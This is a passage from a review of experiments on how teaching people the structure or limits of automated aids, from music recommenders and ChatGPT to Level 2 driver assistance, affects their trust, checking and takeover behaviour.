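Kieras and Bovair argue from these results that knowing how a device works helps only if the user can infer the operating steps from that knowledge. The knowledge can be shallow and incomplete, as long as it connects the controls to the user's goal. The user must also need to infer the steps. Telephone users, for example, do not benefit from understanding the switching network, because the steps for making a call are few and easy to learn.

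The phaser lesson could not test this properly because it mixed a wiring diagram with a *Star Trek* story and invented physics. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated these in an experiment with 30 people. Some learned how the controls, lights and components were connected, with or without the story. Others read only the invented physics, including matter-antimatter reactions and collapsing "energon rings", and the rest learned neither. All then had to work out how to operate the panel.

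| What participants learned | Average actions per situation |
|---|---|
| Neither connections nor story | 24.3 |
| Story and physics only | 17.7 |
| Connections only | 6.3 |
| Connections and story | 6.3 |

The physics had no statistically significant effect, but the two groups that did not learn the connections had five people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Learning the connections had a large effect, and adding the story to them made no difference. The story group had studied a text of similar length and passed a quiz on it, so the effort of learning a theory does not explain the result.

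Kieras also wrote a computer simulation to show how little knowledge the task requires. It contained a description of the connections and about 50 general rules, but no information about how an accumulator stores energy. The program searched for a route from the power source to the phaser bank, listed the control settings that would open it, and then operated the controls. If the phasers did not fire, it used the lights to locate the fault and searched for another route.

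Kieras used the hypothesis to explain why almost all earlier attempts to show that structural knowledge helps people use text editors had failed. The explanations were probably not specific enough for users to work out which commands to type, and users could not have inferred the exit command, "EUN", from any explanation of computing, because a programmer had chosen it arbitrarily. Borgman's result in *The User's Mental Model of an Information Retrieval System* (1999) fits the other half of the hypothesis. She taught undergraduates to search a bibliographic database, giving some a conceptual model of the system and others procedural instructions. The two groups did equally well on simple tasks, but those given the conceptual model did better on complex problem-solving tasks.

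A driver using ACC needs to infer when to look and when to brake. Knowing that the software discards objects that have never moved helps her with both. The formula for the closing speed of a roadside sign describes the mechanism in more detail but gives her little more to act on. By this hypothesis, a lesson that taught drivers a lot about radar without changing their behaviour would not prove that structural knowledge is useless, because the lesson might have covered the wrong part of the mechanism.

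### Operating a panel and watching a road

Kieras and Bovair's experiments cannot show whether structural knowledge makes people better at monitoring. Every trial began with an instruction to operate the panel, so participants were already paying attention to it. Half of the test trials involved a malfunction, and a participant who pressed the button and saw no flash knew at once that something was wrong. In contrast, a driver supervising ACC may go months without a failure, and the car may give no sign when one occurs.

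Even so, two of the results bear on the rival predictions about monitoring. The model group could connect failures to causes, as the better-timing prediction requires, since someone who thinks a machine fails at random has no reason to watch it more closely at one moment than at another. But the participants who declared the device dead without pressing the button drew a conclusion instead of checking, as the excessive-trust prediction would suggest, except that they trusted their own reasoning rather than the machine.

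### Correcting a music recommender

Software that learns from its users poses a different problem because its rules change with use. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza and colleagues ran an experiment with a music recommender that built internet radio stations. Users could correct its choices by rating songs, asking for something more energetic, or telling it to prefer or avoid certain descriptions.

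All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on using the music recommender. Thirty also had a further 15 minutes on how it worked: which features of the sound it extracted from audio files, where it found descriptions of artists, and how it weighted the words in those descriptions to determine which artists were similar. Everyone then used the system at home and came back on the fifth day.

Six multiple-choice questions measured understanding. In each, people were given a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and chose the action that would best achieve it. The extra lesson was structural, but the questions tested whether people could choose the right action, which Kieras and Bovair would expect knowledge of a relevant mechanism to help with. The group that had the lesson scored significantly higher on both the first day and the fifth. Neither group's average changed significantly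 between those days, so the 15-minute lesson improved understanding more than days of use did.

Using the device did, however, make the other group more confident. On the first day its members rated their confidence in their understanding at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the group that had learned the mechanism. By the fifth day the ratings were 5.25 and 5.3, so the difference in confidence had disappeared, although the groups still differed in understanding. This result would be expected from the illusion of explanatory depth.

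Better understanding did not clearly lead to better results. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their playlists, and a person's final score did not predict satisfaction. Kulesza and colleagues emphasise that people whose scores rose most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, but this relationship explained only 7 per cent of the variation. Individual rises may also be partly due to chance, since average scores barely moved, and people who enjoyed adjusting the recommender may have learned more as a result.

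Users did not have to watch for failures here either, because a listener hears a bad recommendation as soon as it plays, and the harm is a few seconds of unwelcome music. The same is broadly true of the email-sorting program that Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). The program showed users which words had led it to put a message in a folder and let them adjust the importance of those words. Compared with a conventional program, it increased users' understanding by 52 per cent and let them correct mistakes up to twice as efficiently. But users received the explanations and the new controls together, so the controls may have contributed as much to the gain in efficiency as the understanding did.

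### Complete explanations and accurate ones

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza and colleagues, 2013) examines how much of a mechanism people should be told in order to learn it (completeness) and how far the explanation can be simplified (soundness). The researchers varied the two separately. They played up to eight recommended songs to each of 17 people, gave them explanations on paper, and asked them after each song why the system had chosen it.

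The recommender found listeners with tastes similar to the participant's, then used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like. Each tree was a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The most sound explanations showed a sample of the real trees. Less sound ones showed either one tree that approximated the combined result of all 100 or a single test on one feature. More complete explanations included a flow chart of the whole process, the system's certainty about each song and more of the similar listeners.

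| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding; most trust in the explanations |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | Among the worst scores; more requests for clarification |
| Low | High | Second-best average score; the three lowest ratings of trust |

Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to be the best compromise. People who received detailed trees without the flow chart concentrated on the trees and missed how the system fitted together. Each group had only four or five people, so these observations should be tested in a larger study, and there was no comparison group without an explanation of the mechanism. The researchers measured trust in the explanations, which is different from trust in the recommender.

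Even the best-informed participants all assumed at some point that the system used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although each had a complete list of the features it used. Similarly, a driver could know that her car has a camera but wrongly assume that it recognises everything she can see.

Participants had good reason to put little trust in oversimplified explanations. One could not understand why the explanation repeatedly mentioned loudness but nothing else about the songs. She noticed the problem because she could compare several songs in one session. A driver with an unsound explanation of her radar can rarely make such comparisons.

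## Experiments on relying on a decision aid

A decision aid recommends an answer, which a person can accept or check. For example, a doctor can accept a program's reading of a scan or examine the scan herself. Unlike someone listening to a recommended song, she may never learn that the program was wrong unless she checks.

Teaching people about an aid can change how much they trust it, how much they check it and how many of its errors they detect. It can change one of these without changing the others. For instance, a doctor who examines every scan may still miss what the program missed.

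Researchers also distinguish two mistakes people make with an aid. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and a commission error is following advice that is wrong. A driver who fails to brake for a stopped van because ACC has not reacted to it makes an omission error.

### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave a verdict on each slide. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who had the explanation trusted and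 relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

The same explanation could therefore help students by keeping them from abandoning a good aid, or harm them by encouraging them to stay with a bad one. Suppose the explanation is that a tree's shadow can resemble a person. A student who knows this will no longer be baffled by a false alarm, but she still cannot tell which alarms are false without studying the slides herself.

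A useful measure is discrimination, the difference between how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Greater trust does not improve discrimination if it raises both rates equally. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), a paper on AI writing assistants, cites an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. A source gives the reader something to check the suggestion against, which an explanation may not.

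### Being warned of failures and experiencing them

Besides explaining an aid's errors, trainers can prepare people for them by letting the aid fail during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared this with a simple warning. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled the oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a spacecraft cabin. When a fault occurred, an aid called AFIRA normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. Students could check AFIRA by clicking to see readings such as tank levels and gas flows, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. Checking took time away from two minor tasks they also had to do.

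All the students spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day, the researchers warned them that AFIRA might fail and that they should cross-check it. AFIRA then worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students but missed two of the ten faults for the others, and the researchers gave those students feedback to make sure they knew about the misses.

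In the 100-minute test that followed, AFIRA handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, including the first nine. It missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure in the test | Warned only | Warned, and saw AFIRA miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while AFIRA reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault that AFIRA missed | 80% | 18% |
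| Students who overlooked the second fault that AFIRA missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages are rough because the analysis covered only 23 students, but the difference at the first fault AFIRA missed is too large to attribute to chance. The warning accurately described AFIRA's limits and the students' duty, yet most of those who had only the warning still overlooked that fault. They did much better at the second one, so they seem to have learned from a single failure in the test what they had not learned from the warning.

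However, the students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced. Those who had seen AFIRA miss faults checked more readings during quiet periods but were no more thorough in verifying its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training verified later diagnoses more thoroughly but checked no more often when the aid was silent. By analogy, a driver who has felt ACC lose its target on a bend may watch more carefully on bends but no more carefully behind a lorry.

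Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked, on average, 89 per cent of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it did so right after looking at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Measures of checking, like measures of where drivers look, can therefore overstate how much people notice.

Neither group learned how AFIRA arrived at its diagnoses. The experiment compared two ways of learning about the aid's limitations, so it does not show whether knowing how the aid works would have carried over from one of its functions to the other. The students knew the life-support system well enough to diagnose its faults by hand, but most of them still followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis.

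Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that both experts and novices make omission and commission errors with imperfect aids, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent this. The results for AFIRA's missed faults suggest a milder conclusion, because training greatly reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. The review also finds that people check automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, as they did for these students.

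### Showing people the whole mechanism

AFIRA's reasoning was hidden from its users, but some aids are simple enough to be shown in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people used such an aid, a statistical model, to estimate the prices of New York flats.

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights (a "clear" model), while others saw the predictions but not the weights (a "black box"). Everyone priced the same flats, and for nearly all of these flats every group saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers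 presented the model.

Someone who sees the two weights has almost complete structural knowledge of a very small model. She can work out its prediction for a new flat. She can also see a weakness, since two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price even if the flat has only one bedroom.

The original experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, even though everyone would have done better on average by copying it.

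The researchers showed participants two unusual flats last. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to that price than people who could not, even though the weights exposed the error. The other flat had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one, whether or not those with the model could see the weights.

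A repeat with 750 new participants used prices a tenth as high, to match those in the rest of the country, and gave much the same results. Being able to predict a model's output evidently does not make people good at detecting its errors. To detect an error, they also need some idea of the right answer, and they have to compare it with the model's output.

### Lessons on how language models work

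A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has too many weights to show anyone, so a lesson on how it works can only be a summary. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested such a summary on 36 final-year students from Estonian secondary schools. Seventeen read a short text about what ChatGPT can do. The other 19 read the same text with a longer continuation, which explained that ChatGPT generates text by predicting the next word, showed examples of its mistakes, and advised readers on writing prompts and verifying facts. The continuation therefore mixed structural, limitation, functional and role content. The students spent about three and a half minutes on it on average.

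Each student then tackled eight maths puzzles, with a screenshot of an answer from ChatGPT for each. Four of the answers were wrong.

| | Short text | Text with the mechanism, limits and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Correct answers accepted | 81% | 63% |

The small reduction in over-reliance (d = 0.25) could easily be due to chance. Here d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The students' greater tendency to reject correct answers was statistically significant (d = 0.78). Discrimination fell from 25 percentage points to about 14, but that change may also be due to chance in such a small sample. Students who read the longer text took no longer to decide whether to accept an answer, so they seem to have become more doubtful without checking more.

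Half of ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were wrong, but doubting an aid does more harm when the aid is right more often. If the same acceptance rates applied to an aid that gave 90 correct answers out of 100, the longer text would lead people to accept 0.7 fewer wrong answers and reject 16 more correct ones. People would probably trust a better aid more than these rates imply, but a study that measured only over-reliance would still miss most of the lesson's effect.

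The students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times, but chose the correct option in only 22 of those cases.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues had more success with a longer lesson in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026). They analysed data from 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. These pupils were taught how language models generate text and why they can be wrong, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

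Pupils from the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67 per cent in the other group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent in the other group (d = 0.80). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, though their self-reported trust hardly changed. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

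These results are less secure than they appear. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed beforehand, and 27 pupils who attended were absent from the test. Asking a chatbot another question is also a limited check, because both answers come from the same source.

The Estonian students read about ChatGPT for a few minutes, while the French pupils spent part of two hours questioning a language model. Bainbridge's warning about theory without practical exercises suggests that the French workshop would work better. But no group had the practice alone, so the workshop might have worked just as well without the explanation of how language models generate text.

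Reading alone can sometimes reduce over-reliance. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text did so by warning people that a model performed worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin's warning gave readers some guidance about when to doubt the model, because it described a condition in which the model was likely to fail. In the Estonian text, students read that ChatGPT's mistakes were unpredictable, which is a reason to doubt every answer equally.

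*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of learning how a system works. In it, 141 people played the part of a language model going through training, and 133 in a comparison group did not. The role-players reported higher AI literacy afterwards than the comparison group (55.2 versus 51.4, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations). Trust fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the comparison group. This may be because both groups' materials discussed the limitations of AI. If so, learning about the limitations lowered trust, and playing through the training added little to the drop.

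Reported AI literacy also does not reliably indicate good judgement. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* (Neuroscience News) describes a study in which more AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance more than novices did. This correlation does not show that learning about AI caused the overconfidence, but it resembles the illusion of explanatory depth.

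### Excusing errors and overlooking them

Knowing more about an aid might make people rely on it too much for two reasons. Knowing the mechanism may make errors seem understandable and therefore excusable, or the details of the mechanism may take up attention that people need for the case in front of them. People can only excuse an error they have noticed, so if the first explanation is right, they should see the error and then go back to trusting the aid too readily. Under the second, they should miss the error.

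Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues give a version of the first explanation in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026), their plan for an experiment with programmers. It draws on correspondence bias, the tendency to blame behaviour on someone's character rather than on the situation. Suppose a coding assistant has no access to the data file it has to use, so it guesses the column names and gets them wrong. A programmer who does not know how the assistant works may conclude that it is incompetent, while one who does will blame the missing file. Leffrang and colleagues predicted that AI-literate programmers would take less of the bad advice than less literate programmers, and more of the good advice that followed.

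On this account, excusing an error can be good judgement. If the missing file caused the problem and the programmer supplies it, she has reason to trust the next suggestion. She over-relies only if she excuses the error without fixing its cause. Dzindolet's students were closer to the second case, because explaining why the aid might err did not prevent further errors.

The published plan contains no results, but a summary by OwnYourAI, also called *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, reports some for 542 US programmers. Programmers with higher AI literacy relied less on the assistant's advice, especially when the advice was flawed. This is only a vendor's account, but it supports the prediction about bad advice and would count against the idea that knowledge generally makes people lenient.

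The experiments with flats test the attention explanation better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed two possible flaws in their original procedure. The weights might have distracted people from the odd layout. Also, people who could see the weights had just worked out the model's inflated price for themselves, and that figure was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, so it might have raised that estimate.

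In a further experiment with 1,000 people, participants priced all the flats before they knew that a model would be available, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − initial estimate|

Someone who started at $600,000, saw a prediction of $1 million and settled on $800,000 would score 0.5. People who saw the two weights scored about the same as people with the eight-feature black box, so knowing the mechanism did not make the advice more persuasive. Seeing the weights also did not make people worse at correcting the prices of the unusual flats. This may be because they had already studied each flat and estimated its value.

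The last experiment, with 800 people, tested attention more directly. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, so their own guesses could not influence them. For two one-bedroom flats with three bathrooms, half of the participants saw a red notice about the unusual layout, with a request to take it into account. Without the notice, people who could see the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who could not. Both groups corrected more when they saw the notice, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

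This is fairly good evidence that people had overlooked the layout. If they had noticed the extra bathrooms and excused the model, a reminder should have changed less. They were also unlikely to excuse the model because the odd flats came at the end of the original experiment, and participants had not seen the model make that kind of mistake before then. People who saw the two weights also did not consistently express more confidence in the model. Their ratings were a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale in the original experiment, but the repeat found no significant difference.

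The researchers' term, "information overload", is nevertheless a strong description of two weights. The clear model with eight features did produce the worst estimates on ordinary flats, as overload would predict, but showing two weights was enough to do harm on the unusual ones. Perhaps visible arithmetic makes a price look justified, since anyone who sees $350,000 per bathroom can see where the extra money comes from. The red notice would counter that impression too, because it pointed out the layout and told people to consider it. The experiment therefore shows that directing attention to the anomaly solves the problem, but it doesn't establish how the weights affected people's thinking.

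The researchers themselves used the same weights to choose flats that the model would overprice, which were those with too many bathrooms, and they note that a black box would have made the analysis harder. The participants could also see the weights on the screen, but they were busy pricing one flat after another, while the researchers were looking for cases where the model would fail. A driver approaching a queue is in a similar position to the participants, but has even less time to reason.

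## A simulator experiment that compares the two kinds of teaching

Drivers have to rely on what they remember of a lesson, unlike the people who priced flats. In *Trust rises, attention falls*, Chouchane and colleagues (2026) gave drivers different lessons about a Level 2 car and then had them supervise it in a simulator. One lesson focused more on how the system works and another on where it fails, so the experiment is close to a direct test of structural against functional teaching. The formula δ = α − α′ for a driver's shortfall in awareness comes from the same team.

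The experiment used a simulator at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, with a real car cabin on a moving platform surrounded by a 360-degree screen. The 55 participants were licensed drivers who had never used Level 2 automation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three briefings, each about five minutes long, and told everyone to monitor the system and be ready to take over. After a short practice drive, each participant supervised the automation for about 15 minutes on a motorway in moderate traffic, at roughly 80 km/h. Nearly 12 minutes in, another car cut in. At the end of the drive, the vehicle ahead braked harder than the automation could, and the car used a sound and a visual signal to alert the driver to take over.

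### What the briefings taught

Chouchane and colleagues call the second briefing "capability-focused" and the third "limitation-focused". Sorting the two briefings' content into the four kinds of knowledge shows how much they had in common.

| Content | Minimal briefing | Mechanism briefing | Limits briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The car drives without pedals or steering | It controls steering and speed on highways, up to 100 km/h | It controls steering and pedals in normal traffic and weather, up to 100 km/h |
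| Structural | None | Front and rear cameras detect vehicles and obstacles, and accuracy depends on image quality | Poor visibility degrades the sensors |
| Limitation | None | Bad weather makes detection worse and may delay alerts | Rain or fog may delay alerts |
| Role | Watch the road and take over after an alert | Supervise actively | Supervise actively and step in when sensing is impaired |

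The minimal briefing had no structural content. Its script was four sentences long, which seems too short to fill five minutes.

The mechanism briefing explained that bad weather spoils the camera's image, so the system detects less and the alert may come late. A driver who understood this could reason that a dirty lens might have the same effect as fog. But knowing how the camera's image affects detection would not have helped her predict the emergency at the end of the drive, where the automation failed because it could not brake hard enough.

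The limits briefing explained most of the same causal chain. Drivers learned that fog degrades the sensors and delays alerts, and they saw pictures of bad weather doing so. The main structural facts taught only to the mechanism group were that the sensors were cameras, where they sat and what area they covered. The two briefings therefore contrasted structural and functional teaching only weakly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test what drivers had learned, so where the groups behaved alike, drivers may not have absorbed the difference between the lessons.

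### Trust and wandering thoughts

Drivers rated their trust in the automation from 0 to 100 on four occasions.

| Average trust | Minimal | Mechanism | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 58.5 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| After the briefing | 60.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| After the practice drive | 68.5 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| After the main drive | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.8 |

Trust rose significantly over the session, and neither its level nor its rise differed significantly between the groups. Most of the increase came during the practice drive, when the average for all 55 drivers rose from 58 to 69. That drive was a few uneventful minutes on a straight road, which gave drivers very little evidence about how the car would perform in an emergency. The average was still 68 at the last rating, which drivers gave just after the car had failed to brake hard enough.

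The limits group's trust rose by 19.5 points, about twice as much as the minimal group's. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that hearing about the car's limits kept trust down.

Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, found that information given before a drive in a highly automated car did affect trust. Takeovers and malfunctions temporarily lowered trust, but transparent information beforehand prevented the drop. The two results may be compatible. All three Japanese briefings prepared drivers for an alert, so an alert should not have lowered anyone's trust much.

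After the takeover, drivers estimated how much their thoughts had wandered, from 0 (thinking about driving as much as in manual driving) to 100 (never thinking about it). The averages were 27.5 in the minimal group, 28.7 in the mechanism group and 38.8 in the limits group. These differences were not statistically significant, so they did not support Chouchane and colleagues' prediction that the limits briefing would reduce mind-wandering. Drivers whose trust grew more reported more mind-wandering, but the growth in trust explained only about 9 per cent of the variation.

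Drivers can still notice things when their minds wander. In *Bears in our midst*, a study of Level 2 driving on real roads, participants encountered a vehicle carrying an oversized pink teddy bear. Those who remembered the bear better also had more instances of mind-wandering.

Despite its title, *Trust rises, attention falls* does not show attention falling over time, because the researchers asked about mind-wandering only once and analysed gaze during a single 24-second period. *Supervisory Gaze Behaviour Under Different Automation Durations in Level 2 Driving*, a companion experiment by much the same team (Chouchane, Lee and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. In it, 43 drivers supervised the automation for either 5 or 15 minutes. After the longer drive, people responded more slowly to the takeover request and were less likely to look back at the road after checking a mirror.

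### Faster than whom?

The briefings did make some difference to how soon drivers responded when the car asked them to take over.

| Time from request to takeover | Minimal | Mechanism | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers measured | 18 | 14 | 21 |
| Median | 2.7 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Middle half of drivers | 2.1 to 2.9 | 1.7 to 2.5 | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Slowest driver | 22.9 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

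The mechanism group's median was about 0.6 seconds shorter than the limits group's, a statistically significant difference. A car at a steady 80 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. The researchers had predicted that the limits group would be fastest.

The mechanism group was not significantly faster than the minimal group. The effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen driver from the mechanism group would be faster than one from the limits group about 78 per cent of the time, and faster than one from the minimal group about 69 per cent of the time. A driver from the minimal group would be faster than one from the limits group about 59 per cent of the time. Since the minimal group falls between the other two, explaining the mechanism may have made drivers faster, dwelling on limits may have made them slower, or both. The experiment does not settle whether explaining the cameras improves on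 the few sentences in the manual, which is mainly what a carmaker choosing what to teach would want to know.

One driver in the minimal group took 22.9 seconds. By then the car must have either stopped or hit the vehicle ahead, so the driver had effectively failed to take over. The researchers kept the driver in the analysis but compared ranks instead of averages, which kept one extreme time from dominating the result.

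Timing stopped when the driver pressed the brake or accelerator, or turned the wheel past a set threshold. A driver who pressed the accelerator by mistake would have counted as taking over. Chouchane and colleagues report how soon people acted but not how well they braked or whether they avoided a collision.

The alert matters even more because it warned every driver that something was wrong, so the experiment measured how quickly people respond to an alarm. A supervising driver also has to notice hazards that set off no alarm, such as a stationary vehicle that ACC has filtered out. *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, an earlier study of novices in partial automation, treats the possibility of a missing alert as something drivers may need to learn about. In the Japanese experiment, drivers in the mechanism and limits groups heard that an alert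 might come late, but none of them had to respond without one.

Drivers can also learn to take over faster without learning much about the mechanism. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 48 new drivers to use a Level 3 system. A baseline group learned only how to use the system. A second group also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's responsibilities, and a third had takeover practice as well. The second and third groups both looked at the road and took over sooner than the baseline group, but trust did not differ between the three. The content was mostly about limits and roles, so a faster takeover does not by itself show that drivers are using structural knowledge.

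### Eyes on the displays

The researchers analysed where drivers looked during the 24 seconds around the other car cutting in. They had usable recordings from 47 people. Before the experiment, they had committed to two measures. The first was how reliably drivers looked back to the road ahead after checking a mirror. The second combined this with the time drivers spent looking at the road ahead and off to the sides. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups.

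The mechanism group looked at the car's displays for longer, both in total and per glance. Both differences remained significant after a correction for the number of measures tested. The difference in how often the drivers glanced at the displays did not, so the researchers' later remark that the mechanism group checked them "more frequently" goes slightly beyond their evidence. They also don't report the extra time in seconds, so it is hard to judge whether it was large enough to matter.

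Chouchane and colleagues regard the extra looking as a benefit. They suggest that drivers who understood the system could make better sense of its displays. This is plausible, because when a car cuts in, a driver who knows that cameras have to detect it has a reason to check whether they have. Monsaingeon and colleagues likewise counted such looks as good attention.

A display can show only what the system has registered, so if the cameras miss an object, the driver will notice it only by looking through the windscreen. NHTSA sums up the driver's duty at Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates partial automation partly on whether it keeps the driver's eyes on the road. By that standard, a longer glance at the instrument panel counts as more time looking away, and at 80 km/h the car travels 22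 metres in each extra second.

The extra display time did not obviously reduce the time drivers spent looking at the road. During the 24 seconds, the mechanism group looked at the road ahead for 11.2 seconds on average, the minimal group for 11.7 and the limits group for 11.8. However, individuals varied by about 5 seconds around these averages, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of two seconds. If structural knowledge improves the timing of attention, the mechanism group should have looked ahead more than the others when a car cut in, but it did not.

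The experiment provides little evidence that the mechanism group took over sooner because it was watching the displays. The gaze recordings come from about three minutes before the takeover request, and people looking elsewhere could still hear the request. The two main gaze measures did not predict takeover time, and the researchers do not report testing whether display glances did.

### Small groups and a missing driver

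With groups of 15 to 20 people, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. A simple comparison of 15 people with 20 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation. For mind-wandering, one standard deviation was more than 20 points, roughly twice the largest difference between any two groups. The briefings may well have had moderate effects on mind-wandering or scanning that the experiment was too small to detect.

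The groups also differed before the briefings. People in the mechanism group drove an average of 7,400 km a year, compared with 16,400 in the minimal group and 14,900 in the limits group. Nobody in the mechanism group drove more than 15,000 km, while a quarter of the minimal group drove over 24,000. The mechanism group was also the youngest, averaging 37 years old, compared with 44 in the limits group. Younger people might react faster, and people who drive less might look at an unfamiliar dashboard for longer, so these differences could partly explain both findings. The researchers do not report an analysis that adjusts for age or mileage.

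Random assignment should make such gaps rare, but the mechanism group had only 15 members because of missed appointments and withdrawals, while the other two groups had 20 each. If people dropped out for reasons related to age or driving experience, the remaining members would no longer be a random selection.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The limits group had 20 members but 21 takeover times, while the mechanism group had 15 members but 14 times. Someone may have recorded a driver under the wrong group. The groups are so small that if the slowest driver in the limits group actually belonged to the mechanism group, the difference between the two would probably no longer be significant after correction. This is the worst case, and moving a faster driver would change much less.

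The trust analysis has a similar problem. Its degrees of freedom imply 52 drivers, but the table of ratings lists 55. The reported effect size for the rise in trust is also too small. The researchers give a partial eta squared (the share of the relevant variation that an effect explains) of 0.09, but their sums of squares give 0.30.

The reported average for one of the gaze measures is hard to reconcile with its parts. The measure adds up the chances that a driver will look back at the road from each of three mirrors, so it cannot exceed 3. For the rear-view mirror, the mechanism group's chance averaged 0.36. Even if its members had always looked back at the road from both side mirrors, their total would have been 2.36, but the reported average is 2.56. The two averages come from slightly different sets of drivers, which might explain some of the discrepancy. This was one of the measures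 chosen in advance, but the discrepancy makes the finding that it did not differ between groups less secure than it seems.

### Do rules lie idle without a cue?

The limits briefing had no measurable advantage over four sentences of basic instruction. DeGuzman (2023) reports in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that other research gives mixed results on whether knowing a system's limits changes trust and reliance. Chouchane and colleagues explain their result with Rasmussen's distinction between rules and reasoning. A driver who learns that the system works poorly in fog has a rule to apply when she sees fog. The researchers write that drivers saw no such cue during the drive, so they had no occasion to use the rule, whereas understanding how the car senses its surroundings can help in any conditions.

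Worse, they suggest that drivers who had heard about specific limits may have waited for visible signs of trouble and relaxed in the meantime. Those drivers would then be like the third driver in the worked example, who is mostly inattentive except during the cue.

If the rules simply went unused, the limits group should have performed like the minimal group, but if drivers relaxed while they waited, it should have done worse. The two groups' takeover times were close, which favours the first explanation. The limits group's higher mind-wandering score suggests that its drivers relaxed, but that difference may be due to chance.

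Neither version explains why the mechanism group should have done better. Its members had also heard that bad weather impairs the system, so they had nearly the same rule and just as little opportunity to use it. The rest of what they knew was about cameras, which had nothing to do with the car being unable to brake hard enough. They reported as much mind-wandering as the minimal group and did not watch the road more, so general understanding does not seem to have made them more alert.

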